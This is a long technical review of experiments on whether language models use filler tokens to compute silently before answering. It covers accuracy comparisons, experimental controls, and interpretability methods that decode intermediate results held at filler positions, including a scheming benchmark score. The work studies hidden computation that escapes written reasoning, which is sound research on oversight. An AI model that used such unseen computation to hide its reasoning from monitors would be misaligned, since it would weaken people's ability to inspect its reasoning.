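None of the seven open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, clearly gained from filler on arithmetic, but four of them gained on multiplication. Low ability cannot fully explain the lack of gains on arithmetic, because DeepSeek V3.2 started 3 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gained nothing, while Sonnet gained 8.7 points. Brauer and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks in Qwen 3 480B, which rose from 43% to 47% on a task about the positions of letters but did not improve at addition. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use filler.

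With "pause" as filler, Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy was 80.7% when the prompt explained the filler's purpose and 80.8% when it didn't, so the hint in Greenblatt's prompt is unlikely to explain the gains seen with that prompt. When the same filler came before the question, accuracy was 73.4%, within the noise of the 71.8% for immediate answers. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help Opus 4.5 meet a simple hidden requirement without reducing its accuracy on the visible task.

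### Measuring whether the kind of filler matters

If extra computation were the only cause of the gain, 100 tokens of animal names should help about as much as 100 tokens of pi.

To test this, Baherwani and colleagues calculated the gain from each of the 17 fillers and then the coefficient of variation (CV), which compares the spread of the gains with their average:

CV = standard deviation of the 17 gains / |mean of the 17 gains|

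A low CV means that all the fillers help by similar amounts. In one setting, Qwen3-235B did four-digit multiplication with ten solved examples, and the gains had a mean of 2.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.5:

CV = 0.5 / 2.1 ≈ 0.2

All 17 fillers raised accuracy, and a typical filler's result differed from the average by only half a point. Both findings are what one would expect if extra computation were the cause. However, all 17 gains are measured against the same immediate-answer score. If that score were low by chance, every gain would be too high, so the 17 positive results are not independent confirmations.

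The same model and task gave a different picture with 100 filler tokens:

| Solved examples | Mean gain | Standard deviation | CV | Fillers that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 12 of 17 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 of 17 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 12 of 17 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 9 of 17 |

The last row has the smallest spread but the highest CV, because the CV divides the spread by the mean and that row's mean is almost zero. Baherwani and colleagues warn against interpreting the CV in such cases.

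The standard deviation is a better guide here, at 5.2 points without examples and 1.0 to 1.3 points with them. Qwen3-235B's multiplication scores in the comparison of 13 models have a standard error of 0.5 points, so noise could explain much of a 1-point spread but not a 5.2-point one. Baherwani and colleagues describe the dependence on filler type as strong in all their few-shot settings. For this task, the figures clearly support that only when the prompt has no examples.

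A large spread in gains between fillers would not rule out computation as the cause either, because two fillers can provide the same number of positions while one distracts the model more or leaves vectors at those positions that are harder to use. The spread does show that the number of tokens alone cannot predict the gain, so an experimenter who tests a single filler may underestimate what the model can do with extra positions.

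### Rankings that reverse

Solved examples also changed which fillers worked best for Qwen3-235B on multiplication. With five or ten examples, the fillers that had lowered accuracy most without examples gave the best results, and those that had helped most gave the worst. Random numbers and the digits of pi, for example, went from harmful to helpful. Noise alone would not tend to reverse the ranking in this way.

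Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the combination of filler and preceding text, and that attention probably plays a key part. The model may treat a string of digits between a multiplication question and "Answer:" as part of the problem or the answer until the examples show that it is neither. That would explain why digits stop doing harm, but not why lists of words lose their advantage.

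The best filler also depends on the task. On nested arithmetic, none of the 17 helped Qwen3-235B, while on counting variables all of them did. (Most of the other models got nearly all the variable-counting problems right, which is why the table of 13 models leaves that task out.)

Opus 4.5 was less sensitive. With ten examples, almost every filler helped it and none lowered its accuracy. Random strings helped on arithmetic but not on multiplication. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 but did nothing for Qwen3-235B in the comparison of 13 models. Baherwani and colleagues argue from such differences that the gain comes from how each model represents the tokens internally, not from the tokens' meaning. That doesn't quite follow, since two models could also respond differently to the same meaning.

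### Too hard or too easy

Filler can only correct answers that the model was already fairly close to getting right. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.0% on multiplication, both without filler and with each of the 17 fillers. With ten examples, it scored 0.9% on arithmetic in one set of runs, and no filler made a difference. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help.

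A rough calculation shows how far this explanation goes. On arithmetic, filler changed Opus 4.5's odds of being right from 45.8 : 54.2 to 57.0 : 43.0, which multiplies them by about 1.6. Suppose filler improved every model's odds by the same factor:

| Accuracy with an immediate answer | Expected accuracy with filler |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 11.0% | 16% |
| 45.8% | 57.0% |
| 99.8% | 99.9% |

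An increase from 0.9% to 1.4% is five problems in 1,000, too few to distinguish from noise. But an increase from 11% to 16% would be easy to see, and Qwen3-235B went from 11.0% to 9.7% with counting. Its low starting point alone therefore doesn't explain why its score didn't rise. Counting must have helped it less than it helped Opus 4.5, if it helped at all.

GPT-5.5 was already too close to 100% on arithmetic to show much improvement. Its accuracy went from 99.8% without filler to 99.9% with it, which is compatible with both no effect and one as large as Opus 4.5's. Its multiplication results are slightly more informative, since it made mistakes on 1.5% of the problems without filler and on none with it. But the researchers could not prefill its replies, so unseen reasoning might have helped. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to the limit on multiplication, at 96.0%, and its 1-point gain there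 is within the noise. It gained 10.7 points on arithmetic.

### When the model stops following the format

Animal names helped Qwen3-235B count variables. But when Baherwani and colleagues gave 100 tokens of animal names to Qwen3.5-397B, a later model in the same family, its multiplication accuracy fell from 90.6% to 0%. Fruits and the NATO alphabet also reduced accuracy to 0%, and "pause" reduced it to 11.7%. Number sequences were far less harmful. Random numbers lowered accuracy by 16 points and primes by 10, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5, which could be noise.

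Qwen3.5-397B could still multiply, but after the lists of words it stopped using the short answer format in the examples and produced long outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, the outputs became so long that the server timed out once animal names made up a quarter of the filler.

A fall of this kind is not evidence about how the model uses extra computation. A filler could also raise a model's score by making it follow the format more often, as may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro. Experimenters can check for both effects by reporting how many replies had the right format, as well as how many were correct.

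Scores also depend on how the model is run. The 90.6% comes from a copy of Qwen3.5-397B that the researchers ran themselves. The same model scored 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the models. This 8.7-point difference is larger than most of the filler gains in the comparison. Both conditions of a filler test therefore need the same copy of the model and the same settings, and even then the absolute scores may not carry over to another host.

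### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better at answering immediately than the company's earlier models. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of Astra on nine benchmarks, using counting to numbers between 10 and 1,000 as filler. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with accuracy corrected for guessing and the gain in points at each filler length.

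| Benchmark | No filler | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Scheming (numeric) | 92.5% | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The gain on competition maths is large for a model that already solves 77% of the problems. The benchmark's data label, "ryan_math", suggests these are mostly the competition problems Ryan Greenblatt used. If so, filler reduced Opus 4.5's errors by about 11% and Astra's by more than half. Astra also kept improving with longer filler. It had only about half of its gain after counting to 50, while Opus 4.5 got two thirds of its gain from counting to 30.

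However, if Astra is a looped transformer, as Subramani describes it, it may do more computation per token than Opus 4.5. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the gain, because filler does not help with memorised answers. Still, the UK AI Security Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in the institute's test during training.

Hidden reasoning is also unlikely. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a low reasoning setting and instructed the model to give its answer as the first token. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 replies.

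The post lists Hash among the tasks that need serial reasoning, but filler still helped a little. Filler may make a calculation more reliable when the model can already complete it some of the time, as with the chains of equations that Brauer and colleagues used. Astra made no mistakes on the N-hop lookup benchmark even without filler, so filler could not improve its score. Scores on two other benchmarks were also 99% or above and barely changed.

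The loss on the scheming questions is harder to explain. With only 106 questions, a 14-point fall is about 15 questions, but it is well outside the margin of error for the three shortest fillers. If the filler were distracting the model, a longer count should do more harm, but the shortest count did the most harm. The filler prompts included an extra sentence in the instructions, which may have changed how Astra approached these questions. Running the test with that sentence and no filler would help separate the sentence's effect from the filler's.

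## Other explanations for a gain from filler

Filler can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't use the filler positions to work on the question. The filler prompt may contain helpful instructions, or the model may have reasoned in words in some of its replies. The extra tokens may also change how the model reads the question, or how it divides its attention when it answers. Researchers have tested all these explanations, but mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

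### The wording of the prompt

A reader of *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* asked whether the gain could come from the filler prompt's sentence about extra space, which a model might take as a sign that a correct answer matters more than usual. Greenblatt then tried other versions of the prompt with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

| What the prompt tells the model | Filler | Accuracy |
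|---|---|---|
| Nothing about filler | None | 45.2% |
| Filler will give it extra space | Counting to 300 | 51.1% |
| Nothing about filler | Counting to 300 | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" will follow | Counting to 300 | 51.1% |
| Filler will give it extra space | None | 45.8% |

Opus 4.5 solved only about five more of the 907 problems with the sentence but no filler than with the ordinary prompt. Filler without the sentence raised its score by 5.2 points, compared with 5.9 points for the two together. The standard error of a paired comparison on these problems is a little over 1 point, so the sentence could add 2 or 3 points but is very unlikely to add 6.

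Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result on nested arithmetic, with "pause" as filler. Opus 4.5 scored 52.5% when the prompt explained the filler, 51.7% when the prompt didn't, and 45.8% when the model answered immediately. Nobody has published the same check for other models, although Greenblatt strongly expects Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to behave the same way.

Even with the sentence removed, the filler itself could be a cue, for instance that the problem is hard. Such a cue should work about as well at any length, but Opus 4.5 gained more on the competition problems from counting to 300 than from counting to 30. Counting to 30 was enough for most of the gain, though, so a cue could still account for part of it.

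The solved examples in the prompt might also explain the gain. Brauer and colleagues argue that they don't, because the examples have the same structure in every condition, while accuracy depends on the length, order and placement of the filler. For instance, accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences than with ordered ones. This shows that examples alone are not enough to produce the gain, but examples that contain filler might still prepare the model better than examples without it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the filler in the examples and removing it after the test question, although the test question would then no longer match the format of the examples.

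### Written reasoning and discarded replies

Some replies contain reasoning in words even though the model was told to output only filler. Including those replies in the filler score mixes in some ordinary chain of thought, but excluding them leaves mostly the easier problems.

The error from discarding replies can be large. Suppose that a test has 500 easy problems, of which a model answers 80% correctly without reasoning, and 500 hard ones, of which it answers 20% correctly. Its true accuracy is 50%. Now suppose that filler does nothing for the model's ability, but that with filler in the prompt it writes out its reasoning on 30% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones. The experimenter keeps 350 easy replies and 50 hard ones, of which 280 and 10 are correct:

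290 / 400 = 72.5%

Filler appears to add 22.5 points and has in fact added nothing.

Baherwani and colleagues saw a bias of this kind in Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic. When they asked the model to write the count itself, it also wrote out reasoning in 61.1% of its replies, and it got 67.4% of the replies without reasoning right. In two other configurations, which kept reasoning below 1% of replies, it scored 58.3% and 57.0%. Immediate answers scored 45.8%, so the apparent gain from filler is 21.6 points in the first configuration and 11 to 13 points in the other two.

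In the first case, the model wrote its own filler, which might also have raised its accuracy. But when the filler was "pause", Opus 4.5 scored only about 1 point higher when it wrote the filler than when it was given it (53.5% versus 52.5% on arithmetic, and 82.0% versus 80.7% on multiplication). So most of the excess in the 67.4% probably comes from discarding the harder problems.

The same bias probably inflates Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. Judging by the margin of error, only about 80 of its 1,000 filler replies counted toward the score, compared with about 410 of its immediate answers. The two scores cover largely different problems, and the ones in the filler score are probably easier.

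Two further runs with Opus 4.6 gave similar evidence. The model scored 90.7% when 90.4% of its replies contained reasoning, and 80.8% when 68.2% did. Accuracy was lower when more replies remained, as one would expect if replies to the hardest problems were the first to be removed.

About 73 of the 80 filler replies were correct, but Opus 4.6's accuracy with filler on the other 920 problems is unknown. Its accuracy with filler on the full set could be anywhere from 7% to 99%, so the 30-point difference doesn't establish that filler helped.

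GPT-5.2 seems to have a milder case of the same problem. Judging from the margins of error, the researchers seem to have kept nearly all of its immediate arithmetic answers but only about 540 of its replies with filler. Its 3-point gain was within the noise and is probably also too high.

Prefilling "Answer:" is the best remedy. Where it is impossible, or where the model has to write the filler itself, the experimenter can work out how bad the bias could be. When Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 generate its own filler, they kept 927 of 1,300 replies. In 21% of the attempts the model skipped the dots and answered at once, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of them, and in 1% it reasoned in words. If the same share of the replies with a count to 25 was unusable and every one of those was wrong, the 45.8% that Kimi K2.5 scored on systems of equations would fall to

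45.8% × 927 / 1,300 ≈ 33%

which is still above its 28.7% without filler. For the 25 dots, where the score was 39.2%, the same worst case gives 28%, so discarded replies could in principle explain that gain. It would take an extreme bias, though, since nearly all of the discarded replies would have to be wrong.

### Filler before the question

Filler before the question cannot attend to it, so it should not help if the gain comes from work on the question.

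Baherwani and colleagues tested both placements with Opus 4.5, using "pause" as filler.

| Task | Immediate answer | Filler before the question | Filler after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 71.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 44.2% | 52.5% |

Placing filler before the question raised one score by 1.6 points and lowered the other by the same amount, both within the noise. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from this placement in the open models they tested.

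These results are evidence against explanations in which filler would help anywhere in the prompt, such as by making the prompt longer or more unusual. They don't rule out explanations in which filler helps only if it comes between the question and the answer.

### Meaningless tokens that help from the front

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, did find gains from tokens placed before the question. They put a row of slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) and a mathematics question, and tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Every model's average score over five runs improved on both benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 (500 problems) and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024 (30 problems from a high school competition).

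Shi and colleagues do not claim that the model computes anything at the slashes. In their account, the slashes change how the model processes the question that follows. Attention weights must sum to 1, so any weight that a question token gives to the slashes leaves less for everything else. The slashes are all alike, so together they also add nearly the same vector to each question token:

new attention output = λ × old attention output + shift

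If the slashes took 10% of the weight, λ would be 0.9. Shi and colleagues find that this change leaves fewer activations (internal values) close to zero in the feedforward part of the first layer. They suggest that this helps with mathematics because digits, operators and conjunctions have an unusually high share of near-zero activations, so the model may normally represent them too weakly.

To test the idea, they removed the slashes and instead pushed some of the near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero by random amounts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0% on MATH-500 normally, 44.9% with meaningless tokens and 45.8% with altered activations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 72.4%, 75.0% and 73.4%. A gain of this size evidently does not require extra positions.

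But the gains are small, and some are probably inflated by the way Shi and colleagues chose their settings. When they compared slashes with question marks, they tried several lengths and reported the best one for each, yet question marks still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 63.6% to 58.2%. The settings for altering activations also differ by model and benchmark, and the table of settings is blank wherever no improvement appeared. If they chose these settings using the test problems, some improvement would appear by chance. Similar gains from the two methods are therefore only weak evidence that both work the same way.

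The experiment also differs from a filler test in that Shi and colleagues' models wrote out full solutions, while Opus 4.5 had to give a number at once. A small change in how a model reads the question can lead it to write a different solution, as some of the paper's examples show. Asked for the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶, a model without the slashes wrote a Python program, made up its output and answered 10,396. With the slashes, it expanded the expression by hand and got the correct answer, 13,535. In another example, the model again made up a program's output without the slashes and solved the problem by algebra with them. Shi and colleagues selected these examples, but the examples suggest that part of the gain may come from a change in the style of the written solution.

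Shi and colleagues also tested other placements. For one model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.4% without the tokens, 75.0% with them just before the question, 69.6% with them at the start of the system prompt and 51.2% with them at a random place. With the tokens at the end of the input, accuracy was 0% because the model repeated them instead of answering. This result doesn't show whether filler after the question helps, so it doesn't contradict the result for Opus 4.5, which gained only when the filler came last. Solved examples and a prefilled "Answer:" prevent this kind of failure.

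The effect that Shi and colleagues describe is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's gain. It depends on question tokens attending to the meaningless ones, and question tokens cannot attend to filler that comes after them. They can attend to filler in the solved examples, which come earlier in the prompt. However, accuracy did not improve in the test with filler before the question, where question tokens could also attend to filler in the examples if the examples contained it.

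### Blocking attention to the question

Filler after the question could help even if the model doesn't use those positions to work on the question. The position that produces the answer must distribute its attention across the available tokens, and filler can harmlessly absorb weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant text. Researchers call tokens that play this role attention sinks. Filler also moves the answer further from the question, which changes the position information that attention uses.

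Experimenters can test for such effects in an open model by blocking some of the attention between positions. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. They stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, including the question, and left all other attention unchanged.

| Setting | No filler | Filler | Filler with attention blocked |
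|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No examples, counting, separate runs | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

When attention from the filler to the question is blocked, each filler position can draw only on its own token and earlier filler tokens, which are the same for every problem. No operand, partial product or carry can reach it at any layer. The answer position can still attend to the filler, but the content there is the same for every question. Any effect of the filler in this condition therefore cannot come from computation on the question at the filler positions.

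This makes it possible to split the gain into two parts. If *N* is accuracy without filler, *F* accuracy with filler and *M* accuracy with filler whose attention is blocked, then

*F* − *N* = (*F* − *M*) + (*M* − *N*)

Only the first part depends on the filler's access to the question and other earlier text. In the first row, 0.2 points of the 3.6-point gain depend on this access, and the remaining 3.4 do not. In the other two rows, blocking attention raised the score slightly, so there is no sign that any of the gain depends on this access.

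The measurements are noisy: scores in the ordinary filler condition ranged from 47.2% to 50.8% across four sets of runs without examples, so a difference of a point or two between the last two columns means little. The first row also starts 15 points above the second on nominally the same test, so some setting must have differed. But the gain persisted in every row, and also when Baherwani and colleagues blocked only the question. In those runs, accuracy was 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with it and 49.5% with the question blocked.

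Blocking attention does not show which of the other effects is responsible. One possibility is that filler partly makes up for the missing examples. Ten examples raised Qwen3-235B's score from 57.3% to 70.3%, so much of its shortfall without them probably did not come from an inability to multiply. A count followed by "Answer:" might help it respond with just a number.

The result also does not carry over to every model. Qwen3-235B gains little from filler on most tasks, and these tests cover only multiplication. In DeepSeek-V3, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored contents of the filler positions from one question to another, and the second question's answer shifted towards the first's. This could not happen if the filler were only an attention sink.

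### Controls for a filler test

A comparison of filler with an immediate answer needs the following controls before a gain can count as evidence of computation on the question.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Keep the filler but remove the sentence explaining it, then keep the sentence but remove the filler | The instructions caused the gain |
| Leave filler in the solved examples but not after the test question | The examples caused the gain |
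| Prefill "Answer:", and report how many replies contain reasoning in each condition | The model reasoned in words, or only easy problems remain |
| Report how many replies have the right format | Filler changed how well the model follows the format |
| Put the same filler before the question | Any extra text in the prompt helps |
| Choose the type and length of filler on separate problems | The gain is the luckiest of many results |
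| Block attention from the filler to the question | Attention sinks, shifted positions or a fixed cue caused the gain |

If prefilling is impossible, the experimenter can count every discarded filler reply as wrong and every discarded immediate answer as right. Any remaining gain is a lower limit on the gain from filler. For Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, this would put accuracy at about 7% with filler and about 84% with immediate answers, so none of the 30-point gain would remain.

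Shi and colleagues' results show why experimenters need to choose the filler on different problems from the ones they use to measure the gain. On a 30-problem benchmark, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, and an experimenter who tries ten filler lengths will probably find one that gains that much by luck.

The last control requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot use it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. Of these, the evidence is best for Opus 4.5, whose gain survived changes to the wording, prefilled answers and the placement test. But filler before the question leaves the distance between question and answer unchanged and puts no attention sink between them. Some of Opus 4.5's 9-point gain on multiplication could therefore still come from effects like those in Qwen3-235B, and researchers cannot tell how much from accuracy scores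 alone.

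## What models compute at the filler positions

If a model is open, researchers can read the vectors it computes at the filler positions and change them to see whether the answer changes. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results of the calculation at the filler positions in both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In DeepSeek-V3, they also showed that the answer depends partly on what the model computes at those positions.

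### Four tasks

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results a researcher can name in advance. The table gives percent accuracy when models answer immediately and when they answer after filler tokens.

| Task | Example | Intermediate results | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
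| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21, find 3*da* − 79 | 102, 81, 243 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model recalled at least three times out of four when asked for each one alone, so wrong answers should rarely come from missing knowledge. Kimi K2 got easier equations than DeepSeek-V3, so their gains on this task are not directly comparable.

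With counting filler, DeepSeek-V3 gained a net 3 points on two-fact addition. The filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers, and the reported significance level implies that it changed a little over 80 others from right to wrong.

Kimi K2.5, which its developer trained to reason in writing, gained 9 points on two-fact addition and 15 on equations. It also gained when it wrote the filler itself.

### The logit lens

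To choose a token, a model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 has about 129,000 tokens to score. The logit lens does the same with the vector *h* from an earlier layer:

scores at layer 50 = *W* × *h*₅₀

Brauer and colleagues first rescale the vector, as the model does before this step. When "74" gets the highest score at a dot, the model would write "74" there if the remaining layers left the vector unchanged. The method often gives sensible results because each layer adds to the same vector, so what one layer adds can stay there until the end.

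Early layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) finds the logit lens useful in practice but less reliable in early layers. A high score for a number also does not show that the model uses that number. For that reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls the method "correlational rather than causal".

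### Tungsten plus carbon

In the tungsten question, the lens should show 74, 6 and their sum, 80. Brauer and colleagues applied it at every layer and position, with ten dots as filler, and counted how often the highest-scoring number was the expected one. The table shows where DeepSeek-V3 represented each value most clearly, based on the 244 of 1,000 questions it answered correctly.

| Value | Position | Layer | Share of questions |
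|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | The position that produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact is clearest at the start of the filler, and the second is clearest further along. The sum is clearest at the end, in one of the last of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers. When the model answers immediately, the sum also appears at the answer position, but the two facts are fainter and don't appear at separate positions.

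The lens also gives some idea of what goes wrong when a model answers incorrectly. Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from all the filler positions into one ranked list of numbers for each question. Both facts were in the top two for 55% of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers and 34% of its correct ones. The sum was in the top two for only 2% of wrong answers and 22% of correct ones. The facts probably rank higher for wrong answers because the sum isn't there to push them down. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern.

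Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models recall both facts but fail to combine them. But they searched only for the correct sum, so a model that added the numbers incorrectly would look the same. On the letter task, though, the model apparently didn't recall the city at all in some cases. The name of the capital was harder to find when the answer was wrong (for DeepSeek-V3, 48% compared with 58% when it was right).

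Two-fact addition is also the task where filler helped DeepSeek-V3 least, so having the facts neatly arranged across the dot positions evidently does not guarantee a large gain. If most mistakes happen in the addition, extra positions to hold the facts may not fix many of them.

### Where the answer position attends

Brauer and colleagues measured attention on 100 one-fact additions. With or without filler, about 70% to 90% of the attention from the position that produces the answer goes to the instructions and solved examples. Filler changes where the rest goes. At layer 40 of DeepSeek-V3, attention to the question drops from 15.8% to 3–4%, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100 dots.

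The filler positions in turn attend to the question, giving it 5% to 12% of their attention in the middle layers. Late filler positions also give around 20% to earlier filler positions. Information about the question could therefore reach the answer through the filler. But attention weights alone don't show what information moves, and an attention sink would also take weight away from the question.

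### Transplanting the filler

At every layer, each position computes two more vectors from its residual stream, a key and a value. The key determines how much later positions attend to that position, and the value is what they take in from it. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Later positions can access earlier ones only through these keys and values, so replacing the filler's part of the cache replaces everything the filler can pass on to the answer.

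Suppose the answer to one question is the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the answer to another is the atomic number of tungsten plus 62, which is 136. The experimenters run the model on both questions with the same filler. They then copy the filler's keys and values from the tungsten question, the donor, into the silicon question, the target, and let the model answer. The answer position can still attend to the words of the silicon question.

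Brauer and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of one-fact additions in DeepSeek-V3. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all tokens, ordered by the model's next-token probability. In 13% of cases it reached the top, so the model answered the donor's question instead of the target's. That share was 22% among pairs where the model had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

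This is causal evidence because the dots are the same in both questions and the transplant changes only what the model computed at them. The effect is also specific, because damage to the filler could make the answer wrong but wouldn't be expected to favour 136 over other wrong answers.

In 87% of cases, though, the model did not give the donor's answer. The answer position could still draw on the target's question and on anything the model had computed there, so the filler is only one of its sources. The experiment also does not show in what form the filler carries the fact. The filler might also favour 136 if it held the word "tungsten" rather than the number 74.

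The equations give better evidence of the form in which the filler positions hold information. The middle variable, *da* = 81 in the example above, was among the five highest-ranked numbers from the filler in 95% of correctly answered problems. The number given in the prompt, *ab* = 51, was among them in only 22%. The filler positions therefore seem to hold computed values more than copies of the prompt. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted the filler between 409 pairs of problems with different middle values, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, and most of the changed answers were right for neither problem.

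Two-fact addition allowed a more precise test. With 50 dots, the filler takes up 53 positions. Brauer and colleagues labelled a position as encoding a fact if that fact was the highest-scoring number there, at one or more layers, in over 15% of questions. They then transplanted only some of the positions between paired questions that differed in one of their two elements.

| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Rise in rank | Donor's answer given |
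|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 that encode it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 that encode it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions that encode the first fact recover 65/70, or 93%, of the full shift in rank. The partial shifts sum to more than the full shift, so the effects are not additive. This result is good evidence that the logit lens detects information the model uses, since it correctly identified which quarter of the positions would matter. Bharadwaj's reading of the 3SUM model had no such check.

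None of these transplants measures how much of the accuracy gain depends on the filler's contents. Blocking attention from the filler to the question would measure this, and DeepSeek-V3's 30-point gain on equations would be a good test case.

### Decoding without knowing what to look for

The searches above looked for known numbers. An auditor usually would not know which intermediate results to expect, so Brauer and colleagues also built a decoding procedure that needs no correct answers and no training.

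It applies the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60. From each token's probability it subtracts the token's average across all questions, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question is. It then adds up the results over all layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, the judge, uses this list to guess what the first model was working on, without seeing the question or the answer.

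One list in the paper starts with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np", " Californ" and "uranium" appear further down. The question was presumably to add the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron, 93 + 5. The sum, 98, is californium's atomic number, which may be why " Californ" appears.

The table shows the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the procedure's top two guesses included the intermediate result. For two-fact addition, they had to include both facts. Without a judge, the guesses are the two highest-ranked numbers or words. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

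| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek-V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek-V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position | DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

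With Sonnet as the judge, recovery is 82% to 94%. When the procedure misses, the top-ranked values are usually other numbers from the same problem. On the equations, for example, when the middle variable was not ranked first, the next value in the chain was ranked first in 67% of cases.

A capable judge might be guessing from its own knowledge, so Brauer and colleagues ran three controls. When they gave the judge a list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1% or less on most tasks. When they kept only the numbers in the two-fact lists, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36% for DeepSeek-V3 and 73% for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet scored 39% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% for Kimi K2.

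Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks out numbers already in the list, using the element names as a guide. That seems right for most cases, but the 39% suggests that Sonnet can sometimes work out both numbers from the names alone. The names also come from the model's internal vectors, so this is still information from the filler. However, because the judge can use the names, its scores overstate how clearly the numbers themselves appear there, and the scores without a judge are the better measure of that. The judge's instructions also helped it somewhat by telling it to look for two specific numbers.

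### Filler compared with written reasoning

When given filler dots, DeepSeek-V3 works through the equations in the same order of layers as when it answers immediately, but spreads the computation across the dots. Brauer and colleagues compared this with written reasoning, using 500 problems in each condition. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

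The computation at the dots therefore does not look like a silent version of a written solution, which fits the limit on serial depth. However, the comparison is visual and covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim it proves that the model uses a different method in each condition.

A model can also calculate while it writes ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read its vectors with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed the intermediate result, "nine", and then, at later layers, the answer, "seven". Such results almost never appeared without explicit instructions to do the calculation.

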